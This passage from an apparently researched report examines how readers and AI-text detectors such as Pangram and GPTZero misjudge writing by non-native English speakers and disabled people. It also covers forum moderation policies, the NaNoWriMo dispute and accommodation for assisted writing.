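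It also did not test how readers react to English that a non-native speaker actually wrote. This matters more on Reddit, where most people use invented names and many readers have only the text to judge by. If readers there suspect non-native writers more often, the writers' phrasing is a more likely cause than their names. An experiment to test this would need texts by native and non-native writers on the same subjects, with no names attached.

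### The cost of suspicion and the cost of a label

Participants also rated how likely they were to hire each freelancer, from 0 to 100. The average fell from around 75 when they were sure a person had written the text to about 40 when they were sure AI had. The drop was about the same for East Asian and white American profiles. Suspicion may not have caused the whole drop, because readers who dislike a text for other reasons may also be more likely to suspect AI.

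Even if suspicion of AI use lowers everyone's ratings equally, a group can lose more because readers suspect its members more often. If seven more readers in every 100 suspected a group's members, and each gave a rating 35 points lower as a result, the group's average rating would fall by about 2.5 points. An effect that small would be hard to detect in this experiment, which may be why Kadoma and colleagues found no difference in hiring between the groups.

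Replacing suspicion with an honest label may not solve the problem, because labels lower trust too, as in the Airbnb experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Kadoma and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted an e-mail less after learning that AI had helped to write it. In 2024, they wrote that nobody yet knew whether such effects differed between social groups. Their own experiments don't answer this for labels, because they measured readers' suspicions rather than their reactions to an author's disclosure.

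The penalty for non-native writers could be smaller or larger than for others. Readers might excuse someone who says they needed help with English, or they might take the label as proof that the person can't write. They might also judge AI use less harshly when the author discloses it than when they believe the author has hidden it. An experiment could test this by giving different readers the same text, with or without a label, and varying what they learn about the author's first language.

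Whether a writer benefits from an AI label depends partly on how suspicious the text already looks. Suppose that 40% of readers would suspect an unlabelled post and mark it down by 35 points, while the rest would not mark it down. The average loss is 14 points. Because a label informs every reader, it helps the writer only if it lowers the average score by less than 14 points. For a fluent writer whom only 5% of readers would suspect, the label would have to lower it by less than two points.

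Voluntary disclosure therefore makes most sense for people whose writing already sounds like an LLM's, and least for people who can hide their LLM use. If non-native writers are more often in the first group, readers will see labels mostly on their posts and may come to associate AI use with them. A note such as "I wrote this in Korean and had it translated" might harm the writer less than a general AI label, if readers believed it.

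### Why many flags can still be wrong

The experiments on readers give reasons to treat even a large number of flags with caution.

When most posts are human-written, readers' false suspicions can easily outnumber correct ones, as with the detectors that Stack Exchange tested. Gilbert cites an estimate that AI generates around 5% of the content on Reddit. If readers there judged every post as accurately as the lecturers did, more than nine in ten of their suspicions would be wrong. In practice, readers should do better because they can flag only the most obvious cases instead of judging every post.

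Combining several readers' opinions helps if the readers are skilled and make different mistakes. If five readers each have a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting a human text and judge independently, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. With the lecturers' error rate of 36%, the majority would still be wrong about 25% of the time. And if all five believe that formal English comes from ChatGPT, they will suspect the same innocent writers, so adding more readers like them won't help.

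Flags are also weaker evidence than votes, because readers who see nothing wrong with a post usually do nothing. If 1,000 people read a human-written post and each has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging it as AI, it will receive about ten flags. Moderators may mistake those ten flags for agreement, even though the other 990 readers did not object. They should therefore compare the number of flags with the number of readers, if the site shows them both.

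Asking for reasons can make flags more useful. The subreddit r/RealOrAI, where people try to work out whether images, videos and recordings are real, requires anyone who calls something AI-generated to explain why, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). Reasons based on style would help less with text, since Kadoma and colleagues found that some participants took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a human writer. Non-native writers who leave their mistakes in, as dang advises on Hacker News, may therefore still make some readers suspicious.

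It is better to collect these reasons privately. A public accusation can influence everyone who reads the post afterwards, so later flags may repeat the first person's guess instead of adding a new opinion. AskHistorians removes public accusations, which spares the accused and also helps keep flags independent.

Before removing a post, moderators can ask its author about the content, as those at r/changemyview tried to do. These conversations take time, and moderators should let non-native writers reply in their own language or through a translator so that the exchange doesn't become another test of English.

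## Detector errors and writers whose first language is not English

Moderators turn to detectors partly because readers are unreliable at recognizing AI-generated text. In a well-known 2023 test, detectors wrongly flagged most of the essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. The leading commercial detectors now rarely flag text that a person wrote alone, but they often flag a person's draft after an LLM has polished it. Non-native writers have the most reason to ask for this polishing.

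### How detectors score a text

To measure how predictable a text is, a statistical detector looks up the probability that a language model gave each word the writer chose. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, combine these probabilities into a score called entropy:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *N* is the number of words, and *P* is the probability of each word given the words before it. (Models split some words into pieces, but the principle is the same.) Many researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* to the power *H*. Predictable text, including most LLM text, scores low on both measures.

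Simple vocabulary also lowers the score. After "The teacher gave us a lot of", a model might give "homework" a probability of 30%, which would add 1.2 to the sum, and "drudgery" 0.01%, which would add 9.2. A learner who knows only "homework" will write it, as an LLM probably would. Six choices like this in a 100-word passage would lower *H* by about 0.5. Al Ali and colleagues found a difference of about that size between English essays by Chinese students, which averaged 2.5, and those by American schoolchildren, which averaged 2.99.

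Mistakes have the opposite effect, since a misspelt word or a wrong ending is hard to predict. In Czech, which has more complicated word endings than English, this was the stronger of the two effects. Essays by non-native writers averaged 3.48, compared with 3.19 for those by native schoolchildren. A statistical detector is therefore most likely to misjudge a learner who writes simple, correct sentences.

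Some statistical detectors use more than raw predictability. Binoculars, for example, divides a text's perplexity by a figure based on how closely two language models' predictions match. This helps correct for passages that would be predictable whoever wrote them.

Trained classifiers can learn any difference between the human and AI texts in their training data, even an accidental one. Al Ali and colleagues built a classifier that at first seemed biased against non-native writers. It recognised 71.6% of native Czech schoolchildren's essays as human, but only 52.4% of non-native writers' essays. The native essays contained non-breaking spaces, a formatting character that looks like an ordinary space. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the figure for native essays fell to 42.4%.

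### The TOEFL essays of 2023

The best-known evidence of bias comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the American ones.

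Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. A moderator who kept trying detectors until one gave a positive result could have accused almost every writer in the group.

To test whether vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell to 11.77%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays' wording as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share flagged rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. Changing the words nearly reversed the results, which is good evidence that these detectors reacted to vocabulary.

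The experiment also implies, absurdly, that a non-native writer could avoid a false accusation of using AI by using AI. The detectors wrongly flagged the original, human-written essays and missed ChatGPT's wording in most of the enriched ones.

Liang and colleagues called this a pilot study and acknowledged its small samples. The two groups also differed in age and in the kind of essay they wrote, so the gap of 56 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of language alone. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

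Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in more advanced writing. Among 1,574 papers accepted for the 2023 ICLR conference, whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release, abstracts from countries where English is not the main language had lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable. The difference remained among papers with similar review ratings. This comparison doesn't show whether detectors would falsely accuse these writers more often.

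The preprint appeared in April 2023, a month before Stack Exchange told its moderators to stop relying on detectors.

### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Two groups of writers always differ in ways other than the one being compared. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, instead compared earlier and later versions of the same manuscripts. They obtained 135,389 documents, mostly academic papers or admissions essays, from Wordvice, a company whose native-speaking editors correct the English of non-native authors. The editors could use AI to catch mechanical errors, but company policy forbade using it to rewrite anything.

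Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions of each document. They counted any positive result on the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022 as false, because people had little access to LLMs before ChatGPT. The table gives five of the results.

| Detector | Method | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability of words | 100.0% | 100.0% |
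| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison of word probabilities | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models' predictions | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Another table in the paper, for example, puts MAGE's rate on the originals at 21.9%.

The 100% figure reflects the choice of cut-off more than the quality of the detector. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same cut-off, 0.5, for all of them. The original manuscripts averaged 0.98 on the log-rank scale, so practically all of them exceeded it. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false positives. The result is still a useful warning to any forum that downloads a free detector and keeps a default setting.

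The changes in score after editing don't depend on the cut-off, and their direction varied by detector. Editing raised the scores of the detectors based on word predictability, possibly because removing mistakes makes a text easier to predict. It lowered MAGE's average score, by 0.03 in the least edited fifth of the documents and by 0.21 in the most edited fifth. Paying a human editor may therefore make an author's text score as more LLM-like on one detector and less LLM-like on another. The changes were large enough to matter in practice for only seven of the 13 detectors.

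*Style as a Confound* cannot show whether detectors treat non-native writers worse than native ones, because it has no manuscripts by native writers. It also leaves out the leading commercial detectors. One of its authors, Gahye Jeong, works for Wordvice, which supplied the data and has a commercial interest in how people interpret detector results on edited manuscripts. These ties do not by themselves make the findings wrong.

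### Pangram and GPTZero on human writing

Pangram, which the EA Forum uses to label posts, and its competitor GPTZero do far better than most of those 13 detectors on text that people wrote alone. The cleanest test uses writing from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of web pages from 2019 to 2021. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses essays by applicants to an American master's programme in public policy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) uses published abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

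Two other studies tested detectors on human-written texts as a check on their main work. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used scientific abstracts, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used a mix including news articles and Reddit posts.

| Human-written texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram | Wrongly flagged by GPTZero | Study |
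|---|---|---|---|
| 20,100 web pages | 2 pages (0.01%) | Not tested | Visokay and colleagues |
| 5,000 scientific abstracts | 1 abstract (0.02%) | Not tested | *Large Language Model Turnover* |
| Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Isley and colleagues |
| 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | None | None | Karr and colleagues |
| 200 mixed texts | None | None | *Synthetic Sources?* |

The larger samples are much more informative. A detector that makes no errors on 200 texts could still have a false positive rate of about 1.5%. Two errors on 20,100 pages leave much less uncertainty about the rate and are consistent with the 0.004% reported in Pangram's own technical report, which *SnapJudge* (2026) cites.

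These rates apply only to the commercial product. Pangram's developers have also released an open model that anyone can run, and it flagged 1,593 of the same 20,100 pages (about 8%). In Visokay and colleagues' full collection of pages from before 2022, the open model's false positive rate was 4.5% on pages in English alone and 28.5% on pages in English and another language. They had chosen a cut-off that gave a 1% error rate on standard test texts. The errors clustered on particular websites, so page templates may have caused many of them, and a bilingual page isn't necessarily by a non-native writer. Still, a forum that runs the open model can't assume it will be as accurate as the paid one.

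A site that acts on a label such as "partly AI-written" should expect more mistakes than one that acts only on the strongest label. The figures for admissions essays count only essays that a detector classed as AI-written. When Isley and colleagues also counted essays that Pangram labeled "mixed", the detector's false positive rate rose to between 1.4% and 2.8%, depending on the year. Applicants submitted about five essays each, and in 2022 Pangram flagged at least one essay from 11.9% of them.

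Most of Pangram's errors are missed AI texts. In *Large Language Model Turnover*, Pangram classed 26.5% to 45.2% of LLM-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field. In *SnapJudge*, Pangram detected only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs.

The two detectors also give conflicting results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had classed as AI-written and half as human. GPTZero classed 118 of them differently, and 108 of those were articles that Pangram had classed as AI-written and GPTZero classed as human. The true origin of the articles was unknown, so the comparison doesn't show which detector was right, but it does show that whether an editor sees a writer's work flagged as AI-written can depend on which detector the editor uses.

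### Whether non-native writers still face more errors

Al Ali and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate was much lower than the earlier 61%, but the gap between the two groups was still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no relationship with entropy, so predictability no longer explained the gap, and something else about the TOEFL essays must have raised their scores.

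The same detector showed no consistent bias in Czech. It flagged 2% of essays by non-native writers and 1% of those by native schoolchildren. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of the non-native essays and 3.5% of the native ones, but each of these groups had only 29 essays, so the 3.5% represents one essay. A finding about one language may not hold for another, which matters for forums like OpenStreetMap's, where members write in many languages.

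Isley and colleagues ran the most relevant independent test of GPTZero, although the company gave them free access to its detector. They found no evidence that its false positive rate differed for international applicants, or for those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. But they do not give separate rates, and GPTZero made so few errors that a modest difference would have been hard to detect. The applicants also wrote English well enough to apply to a competitive master's programme.

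In their later data, from the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. It had flagged almost nobody in either group before ChatGPT, so most of this difference probably comes from greater use of AI by international applicants. Stack Overflow's analysis had no such baseline, so its country figures left open whether more flags meant more errors or more AI use.

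Companies also report small gaps in their own tests. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on English by non-native writers and 0.01% overall. For Turnitin, a detector popular with universities, it cites rates of 1.4% for non-native writers and 1.3% for native writers on texts of at least 300 words.

*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers in texts of fewer than 300 words. Many forum comments are shorter than that. The EA Forum labels full posts but not comments, so it does not apply its detector to the texts where errors are most likely.

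According to The Brighter Side of News' *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds*, a study in *PeerJ Computer Science* compared several detectors and found that the most accurate one overall was also the most biased, flagging non-native authors' abstracts more often. A detector with this bias can still have high average accuracy if native writers make up most of the test.

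HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from a British higher education think tank, cites a study of 160 genuine student assignments that found no false positives, but concludes that no single accuracy figure holds across tools and samples. That seems right, since the evidence supports low error rates for Pangram and GPTZero on long, fluent texts but is of little use for judging how they handle a three-sentence comment by someone who struggles with English.

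### How a small gap adds up

A difference of a few percentage points in false positive rates can mean that a minority of writers receives most of the false accusations. Suppose a forum runs a detector on 1,000 AI-generated posts and 9,000 human posts, and non-native writers wrote one fifth of the human posts. The detector catches 90% of the AI-generated posts, and its false positive rate is 5% for non-native writers and 1% for everyone else. These rates are invented, but they lie between the 2023 results and Pangram's.

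| Posts | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Human-written, by non-native writers | 1,800 | 5% | 90 |
| Human-written, by others | 7,200 | 1% | 72 |

Of the 162 false flags, 90 fall on non-native writers. They wrote 20% of the human posts and receive 56% of the false accusations.

Only 15% of the 1,062 flags would be false, so the moderators might consider the detector good enough. But if non-native writers also posted one fifth of the AI-generated posts, a third of the 270 flags on their posts would be false, compared with 72 of the 792 flags on everyone else's, or one in eleven. Moderators who give every flag the same weight would therefore treat non-native writers unfairly, even if they never looked at the writers' names.

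At the false positive rates Pangram reports for itself, the same 9,000 human posts would produce only one or two false flags. Even at a rate of 0.1%, though, someone who writes 100 posts has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a person whose ordinary style resembles an LLM's could receive several false flags while most members receive none.

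### Human drafts that an LLM has polished

Many non-native writers now face a greater risk of being flagged when they get help from an LLM than when they write unaided. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's LLMs, refine the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. When the LLM instead wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero flagged 84%.

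Karr and colleagues call the first kind of help light editing, but their prompt told the LLM to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something. Those instructions could lead to changes well beyond grammar, so someone who asks an LLM only to add missing articles and prepositions probably faces a lower risk. The study did not test such limited requests, translation, or non-native writers as a group.

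One experiment compared letters to a dermatology journal by authors from three Asian countries and from the United States. Du and Koga (2025) report in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* that detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) report in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* that after ChatGPT had polished the letters for readability, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the authors' language background. Du and Koga object that many authors at American institutions are not native English speakers, so the two groups may have been more alike than they appeared.

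The advice to non-native writers has thus reversed. In 2023, asking ChatGPT for richer vocabulary protected the TOEFL writers from most detectors. Today, a similar request can cause commercial detectors to flag a text they would otherwise pass. In Karr and colleagues' abstracts from 2023 to 2025, longer words and more academic vocabulary were associated with higher detector scores, although the analysis mixed originals with rewritten versions and may partly reflect the LLM's word choices.

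Luck also affects who gets flagged. *Large Language Model Turnover* found that the share of rewritten abstracts Pangram missed depended strongly on which version of an LLM rewrote them. Two people who ask for the same help with the same kind of text may get different detector results because one uses a newer model. Someone who can afford a human editor probably avoids this problem, since neither detector flagged any of the published abstracts from 2013 to 2015, many of which must have had a human editor's help.

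Even a detector that treats all polished text alike can flag a larger share of non-native writers' posts if they polish more of them. In the earlier example, suppose an LLM polished 20% of the human-written posts by non-native writers and 5% of those by others, which is 360 posts in each group. A detector that flags 64% of polished posts would flag about 230 in each group, or 13% of the non-native writers' posts and 3% of everyone else's.

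Whether those 460 flags are mistakes depends on the forum's rule. They would be correct on Stack Overflow or Hacker News, which ban AI rewording or editing. On LessWrong, they would be correct only where the LLM had edited the text substantially. A moderator couldn't tell how much had changed from a detector's score, but could by asking for the writer's original draft, if the writer had kept it.

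## Disabled writers: assistance, suspicion and accommodation

Like non-native writers, many disabled people use LLMs for wording they would struggle to produce alone, and they risk the same suspicion. But the help they need, and the rules that get in their way, depend on the disability. An exception for translation doesn't help a dyslexic native speaker, and someone who types with an eye tracker may have no rough draft to show a moderator.

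### Dyslexia

Dyslexia mainly affects reading and spelling, but it can also make a text hard to organise. A few months before ChatGPT's release, *LaMPost* (2022) described a prototype that used an LLM to help dyslexic adults write e-mails, including organising and expressing their ideas. Its designers recognised that generated text could take control away from the writer.

In *The Use of Generative AI by Students with Disabilities in Higher Education*, Zhao, Cox and Chen (2025) analysed 124 responses to an early 2024 survey of disabled students at the University of Sheffield. Of these, 36 came from students with dyslexia or a similar learning difficulty. When students described how disability affected their writing, 29% mentioned proofreading, 21% reading and 20% making their meaning clear. About three quarters used generative AI. ChatGPT helped 24 of them refine their writing and 22 structure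 it.

Fewer than 2% of the university's registered disabled students answered, and Zhao and colleagues do not split the results by condition, so the survey gives only a rough picture of what dyslexic people do. But 95% of respondents were native English speakers, so most would gain nothing from a rule that allows AI only for translation.

One student described giving ChatGPT a sentence or paragraph to shorten, noting what it had changed, and then revising the original by hand. LessWrong's moderators recommend much the same method, but it involves comparing two versions closely, which is slow for someone who finds reading difficult.

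Zhao, Chen and Cox (2025) report in a second paper on the survey, *Exploring the affordances of generative AI in academic writing*, that 94% of the students worried about being accused of academic misconduct. Some held back from using AI for this reason, even though they knew it could help them. The second paper also reports that 69% worried about losing their own voice, but the first concludes from the same 124 responses that this did not seem to be a concern. The 69% may include students who were only slightly worried.

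Disabled students don't necessarily use AI more than others. *How is GenAI used by Dyslexic, Neurodivergent and Disabled students* (Fletcher, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey at Nottingham Trent University with only 54 responses, found that 45% used it for study at least a few times a month and 31% never did. Both figures were similar to those for British students in general.

*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a dyslexic student who questioned how much people still need to learn spelling if an AI system can correct every error.

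### Autism

Many autistic people write fluently but find that readers misjudge their tone. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, analysed 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr. Some users who had trouble starting or organising a text gave ChatGPT their unsorted thoughts. Others used it to soften blunt messages or explain ambiguous ones. One wanted to tell a colleague that three requests in a week had produced only a vague promise, and ChatGPT turned this into a neutral note asking the colleague to take the lead.

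The person quoted in the study's title used ChatGPT "to sound less like an AI". On a forum whose readers look for ChatGPT's style, this could make the person sound more like one.

The main complaint about tone changes concerned masking (suppressing autistic traits to fit social norms). One user came to depend on ChatGPT for every e-mail and called it "the ultimate masking", because other people were no longer really dealing with the user. Some autistic people refused to use ChatGPT at all because of its environmental effects or its use of other people's work. The study shows a range of experiences but not how common they were, because Ma and colleagues do not report frequencies and searched only for posts that mentioned ChatGPT.

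Masking in writing is older than LLMs. Many autistic people already spend considerable time and effort adjusting their style so that others won't misunderstand them, according to *TwIPS* (2024). An LLM makes this faster, but it may also impose a style the writer dislikes. Carik et al. studied 61 Reddit groups for neurodivergent people, including autistic people and those with ADHD. Users often found the default LLM output too neurotypical and wrote instructions to correct it, according to *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026).

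Help from another person is not always a good substitute for AI assistance. *NeuroBridge* (2025) reports that Jang et al. found autistic workers preferred LLMs to colleagues for help with communication because LLMs were more convenient, neutral and private.

Changing a message's tone usually means writing new sentences, so exceptions for copyediting are unlikely to cover it. An autistic writer who needs help with tone but not spelling may therefore get no benefit from an exception that helps a dyslexic writer a great deal.

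### Limited movement and dictation

Dictation is often the easiest way to write for people who find typing painful or impossible, but correcting the result can be awkward. *AdaptType* (2026) compared ways of entering text in virtual reality for people with limited upper-body movement. Voice input did best on most measures of workload and usability when participants copied a text, but its advantage shrank when they had to edit. It also fails when users lose their voice, as one participant did.

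An LLM can do some of this editing. A writer can dictate a paragraph, then ask it to remove repetitions and correct a misheard name throughout. LessWrong's moderators accepted this kind of help when they decided that a lightly edited transcript did not have to go in an AI block.

Other communities' advice relies on typing being easy. The EA Forum suggests that writers ask an LLM to point out problems but make the fixes themselves, and BeetleB, the Hacker News user, avoids detection by typing every correction by hand. Typing the corrections removes most of the benefit of using an LLM for someone who finds each keystroke painful or tiring.

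### Communication devices

Some people who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes devices that speak or display what the user composes. People with severe physical disabilities may operate these devices with their eyes or a single switch. In *It's Complicated*, Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) note that text entry can be as slow as two words a minute, compared with over 150 for speech. At that speed, a 100-word forum comment takes 50 minutes.

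LLMs can reduce the work by predicting whole phrases. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) tested SpeakFaster, a system in which the user types a heavily abbreviated message and an LLM expands it. Using it, two people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles, typed with their eyes 29% to 60% faster than with conventional methods. At those speeds, the 50-minute comment would take 31 to 39 minutes, although results from two people may not apply to others.

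Text expanded from abbreviations is hard to classify. Someone might type "idttwow" and choose the expansion "I don't think this works on Windows". The user planned the sentence word by word, but the software produced every full word. On the edit ratio that Shan and colleagues use, the sentence would score 1, the same as fully generated text. A ban based on who produced the wording would also cover it.

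Prediction can also change what people say. Correcting a sentence may take several minutes, so a user might accept "I agree" when they meant "I mostly agree". Frisch and colleagues therefore suggest recording when users accept a prediction that is close enough and when they feel they have to edit it. *Why So Serious?* (2024), a study of humour in AAC, warns that relying too much on suggested text may make it harder to say spontaneous or unpredictable things.

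People who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) also face a suspicion that most writers don't. Frisch and colleagues warn that AI features can make others wrongly think the AI controls the message. A forum label such as "Mostly AI-written" could reinforce that belief.

### Detector results for posts in autism communities

Autistic people can also be suspected of using an LLM when they haven't. Chambers and Kelley's *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a professor whose e-mails someone mistook for a bot's, and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a false accusation. Diagnostic guides describe some autistic people's language as formal, repetitive or pedantic. Formality is one of the signs that made an AskHistorians moderator suspect AI.

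Chambers and Kelley ran an AI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts, each by a different person. The posts came from 13 communities about autism and 12 general ones where people also tell long personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others.

Posts in the autism communities were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. Chambers and Kelley therefore repeated the test on 33,216 longer posts, cutting each to 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of those from the autism communities and 1.2% of the others. After adjustment for other features of the texts, posts from the autism communities had 50% higher odds of being flagged. The absolute difference was about five posts in every thousand, far smaller than the gap Liang and colleagues found for the TOEFL essays.

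The cause is unknown. The posts from autism communities varied in sentence length at least as much as the others, and their wording was about as hard to predict, or slightly harder. Predictable wording, the usual explanation for errors on non-native writing, therefore doesn't fit.

OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so the results can't be applied to Pangram or GPTZero. They may still matter for moderators who use free tools. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a free detection website, and its scores matched the OpenAI detector's to two decimal places, so someone who pastes a post into such a site may be using a seven-year-old model without knowing it.

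Chambers and Kelley also had to infer who was autistic from where people posted, although relatives of autistic people post in autism communities and many autistic people post elsewhere. Mixing the groups would normally make a real difference look smaller, and they suspect that the true gap is larger. But the communities also discuss different subjects and may attract people of different ages, either of which could affect the scores. Some of the posts are from as late as 2024, so a few of the flags could be correct. A test that used only posts from before 2020, and compared people with a confirmed diagnosis to a matched group, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

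### The NaNoWriMo dispute

NaNoWriMo was a non-profit that ran National Novel Writing Month, an annual challenge to write 50,000 words in November. At the end of August 2024, it declared that it neither supported nor condemned AI, but that "categorical condemnation" of AI had "classist and ableist undertones" (404 Media, *NaNoWriMo Says Condemning AI Is 'Classist and Ableist'*). Ableism is discrimination against disabled people.

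In a statement reproduced by the science fiction news site File 770 (2024), NaNoWriMo argued that some writers can't afford to pay a person for feedback. It said others need "outside help or accommodations" because of their abilities, education or command of the language, and may not be able to see the problems in their own writing. It also argued that publishers offer contracts less often to underrepresented minorities, who may then have to cover the costs of publishing themselves.

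Several members of NaNoWriMo's writers board resigned. The organization added a paragraph to its statement acknowledging that some people in the AI business were harming writers, then replaced the statement within days.

Some critics suspected a financial motive for NaNoWriMo's statement, because one of its sponsors, ProWritingAid, sold software with AI rewriting. The author Sarah Gailey raised this suspicion in Stone Soup's *Some Thoughts on NaNoWriMo* (2024) and asked to leave the writers board. Literature & Latte's *NaNoWriMo 2024 AI statement*, from a sponsor whose own software has no AI features, gave a more innocent explanation. It said that staff had spoken to the person responsible, an unpaid volunteer who seemed to have been trying not to offend anyone. Neither account of the motive settles whether NaNoWriMo's argument was right.

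Some of the strongest objections to NaNoWriMo's statement on AI came from disabled writers. In Boss Rush's *NaNoWriMo's AI Stance is a Blow to Disabled Creators* (2024), a former volunteer who had spent 15 years learning to write was offended by the suggestion that disabled people need AI to match others. The fantasy novelist C. L. Polk, quoted in WIRED's *NaNoWriMo Organizers Said It Was Classist and Ableist to Condemn AI*, thought the statement implied that disabled people don't have what it takes to create art.

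Emily Harstone, a professional writer with learning disabilities, made a more detailed case in Authors Publish's *On AI and Accessibility* (2024). Harstone depends on spell-checking but considers it clearly different from generative AI. Harstone wrote that NaNoWriMo appeared not to have consulted disabled people, and that only a small minority of the people Harstone had talked to supported AI.

These objections are convincing against an organisation that claimed to speak for disabled writers without asking them, but they don't show that nobody needs the help. One novelist's ability to write without an LLM doesn't show that someone who types two words a minute can do the same, and Zhao and colleagues found many disabled students who valued AI for academic work. The purpose of the writing matters too. Producing the words was the whole point of NaNoWriMo, whereas a person reporting a software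 bug mainly wants someone to fix it.

Harstone also described harm from the dispute itself. Many authors treated NaNoWriMo's statement as a reason to defend strict spelling and grammar standards, although most disabled writers had not asked for AI. Shortly before the dispute, one commenter had said, in Harstone's paraphrase, that they assumed anyone who made grammatical mistakes was a bot.

NaNoWriMo announced its closure in 2025. Publishers Weekly (2025) mentions the AI dispute along with financial problems and disputes over moderation. Reactor reports that the financial problems began earlier.

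### What accommodation would require

An accommodation is an exception or adjustment to a rule that lets a disabled person take part, whereas an appeal is a request to review whether moderators made a mistake. A dyslexic programmer who wants an LLM to reword an answer on Stack Overflow needs permission in advance, because without it they would be breaking the rule and an appeal should fail.

There is no good evidence on how many communities offer such permission, how often disabled members ask for it or how moderators respond. Public statements that mention disability tend to argue about the ban itself. On Hacker News, dang thinks that banning AI editing protects disabled users from hostile readers. Ad Astra, a writing organisation, denies in its AI policy that opposing generative AI is ableist. Neither statement includes a way for disabled people to request an exception. Asking for one can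 be risky, since r/opensource permanently bans people who try to post and then ask for an exception.

Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. It defines a disability as an impairment with a "substantial and long-term adverse effect" on someone's ability to carry out normal daily activities. Dyslexia, autism and limited movement can all meet this definition. It is unclear how the duty would apply to an AI ban that volunteers enforce on a site with members in many countries, or whether allowing an LLM would count as a reasonable adjustment.

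A rule that permits assistance is useful only if it specifies which kinds. A rule such as "You may use assistive technology" leaves an AAC user guessing whether predicted sentences count. Vague bans similarly leave writers unsure what is forbidden. Harstone, for example, had used ProWritingAid for minor suggestions before it added generative AI, and worried that using it might now break publishers' rules against AI writing.

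Everyone who enforces the rule would also need to know about the permission. If one moderator approves an LLM for dictation but another handles the flags, or if software automatically hides suspected AI posts, the writer's post could still be removed or hidden. A private note on the account, visible to all moderators, would help them apply the permission consistently, and the software would need a matching exception.

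Disabled members could help write these rules. In the Sheffield survey, 96% of the students were interested in helping decide their university's AI policy.

### The cost of revealing a disability

An exception only for disabled people would require them to tell someone that they are disabled, and many have good reasons not to. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes blind and partially sighted software professionals who use AI partly to hide their disability from clients and colleagues. One reported that clients had repeatedly ended contracts within days of learning about the disability. A public note explaining why such a person used an LLM could reveal the disability, and the note might remain searchable for years.

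Telling a moderator privately is safer, but it still means giving medical information to a volunteer who may be anonymous. If an LLM reads the request, it could also be biased against the writer. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which GPT-based screening of job applications penalised qualifications related to disability. No comparable test of forum moderation is available, so the risk there is unproven.

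Requiring proof of disability would exclude still more people. The students in the Sheffield survey had registered with a university disability service after a formal diagnosis. Forums have no such service, and many disabled people have no diagnosis. Chambers and Kelley cite an estimate that 80% of autistic women were undiagnosed at 18.

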